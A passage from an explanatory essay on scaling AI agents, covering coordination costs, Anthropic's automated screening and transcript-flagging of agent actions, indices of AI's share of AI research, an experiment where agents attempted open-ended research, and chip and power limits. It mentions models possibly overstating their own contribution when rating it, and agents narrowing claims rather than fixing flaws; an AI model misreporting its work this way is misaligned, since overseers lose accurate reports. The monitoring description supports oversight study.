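where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of agents. It gives about 69 rounds for six agents and 157 for ten, so the number per agent rises from about 11 to 16. Becker and Murphy assumed that coordination costs rise in this way for people. On a fixed budget, each agent soon has little computing power left for its own part of the task. In a further experiment with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

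The equation describes averages across a few small teams, so it can't predict what thousands of agents would do. For 1,000 agents, it implies about 400 rounds each, but no sensible designer would let every agent talk to every other. AI developers can solve this problem as human organisations do, with managers. *SPD-RAG* (2026) mentions MegaAgent, a 2024 system in which up to 590 agents cooperated by splitting a task through several levels. That many agents form 173,755 pairs, but they need only 589 links if each agent below the top one reports to one other. MegaAgent shows that such a group can operate, but not that 590 agents achieve more than 59.

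SPD-RAG also repeats a figure from Kim and colleagues, that agents working separately multiply errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for a team with a coordinator. The 17.2 figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote, and not of the increase in wrong answers. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

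AI might make coordination easier in ways that people can't. A reader of Grace's essay suggested that copies of an AI could test new ways of working together and immediately pass the best one to every other copy. Kim and colleagues mention that models might exchange their internal data directly instead of writing messages. If either works, a large group of agents could have less trouble coordinating than a human organisation of the same size.

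Supervising thousands of agents also takes work, and Anthropic leaves nearly all of it to software. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in August 2026 the company's systems screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most serious cases. A fairly small staff can therefore run a very large number of agents, provided that the software catches the cases that matter.

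### AI in AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees' tasks change as they gain experience. New staff fix faults that someone else has identified. Later they receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior people decide which problems the team should tackle. AI now does much of the work given to new staff. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

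In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

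Anthropic had its own models produce these ratings from internal messages and other work records. The models might overstate their own contribution or miss decisions that people made in conversation. The steep rise is harder to dismiss than the exact level, since a constant bias would affect both months. But the index measures who did the work, so even an accurate score wouldn't show how much faster research had become.

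OpenAI's figures are more informative about what people still do. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. People still chose the priorities, judged the results and decided what to scale up.

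Researchers at OpenAI ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. The company warns that its supply of computing power also grew over that period, so agents don't account for all of the increase. Agents have clearly reduced researchers' need for people on other teams to fix technical problems. Fewer researchers now ask for this help, and one team has stopped holding regular sessions for such questions.

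AI has sped up research much less than the amount of AI-written code might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report says that research is significantly faster with AI but doesn't yet appear to be twice as fast. This estimate is uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people find it hard to judge such effects. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

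A rule from computer engineering called *Amdahl's law* helps explain the gap between more code and faster research:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and s is how much faster that part becomes. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even writing the code instantly would only double the project's speed. The Decoder reports that checking AI-written code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Some work can't go faster at all. In Anthropic's own example, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, even a self-improving AI couldn't find out early what a drug does over decades of use.

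Anthropic thinks organisations could nevertheless become much smaller. In one of its scenarios, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, and companies of 100 people do what now takes 10,000 or even 100,000. That would greatly reduce the number of people an AI laboratory needs, though it would not by itself reduce the number who supply its chips and electricity.

### Two rejected papers

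Choosing and judging research may be the main thing people still contribute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they have to handle that part too. They took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and additional processors for experiments. The agents could start helpers of their own. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

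The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which people did. They surveyed earlier work, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since nine of the 11 who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a series of errors.

Both papers failed on the research itself, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, some close to what the human authors had first tried, but gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

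Neither agent used even half of its budget for AI, so a shortage of labour didn't hold them back. A thousand more copies with the same judgement might only have run more experiments on the same poor idea. Copies could still help if they pursued different ideas and something could pick out the best one. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether those reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

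Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But the result doesn't show how much AI progress requires original research of this kind. Many improvements come from trying variations and scoring them, which agents already do well. For example, they have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster.

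### Chips, power and repairs

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that programming accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Claude's API. But the growth of AI agents depends on processors, memory and electricity, which come from an industry that people run.

OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for research, and an episode in August 2026 supports this. Within a week, security restrictions on its most capable model, Astra, had cut 59 per cent of the processing capacity that one group of training experiments used for models of that class. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for processors.

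Memory has been one of the scarcest parts. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that accelerators need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would produce in 2026. That December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply more to data centres. Neither company could quickly make much more memory, because a new factory takes years to build.

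Electricity has also held up projects. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it didn't have enough finished buildings with power. These shortages limit how many copies of its models an AI company can add each month, but the world's AI computing capacity has continued to double in well under a year.

Robots do part of the physical work in chipmaking. In chip factories, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software decides where each box goes. But these vehicles follow fixed tracks and handle standard boxes, which is much easier than diagnosing a fault inside a machine with thousands of parts. People, including ASML's roughly 10,000 service staff, still install and repair the machines. Data centres also rely on technicians. Software can detect a failing server and move its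 work elsewhere within seconds, but a person usually has to replace the broken part.
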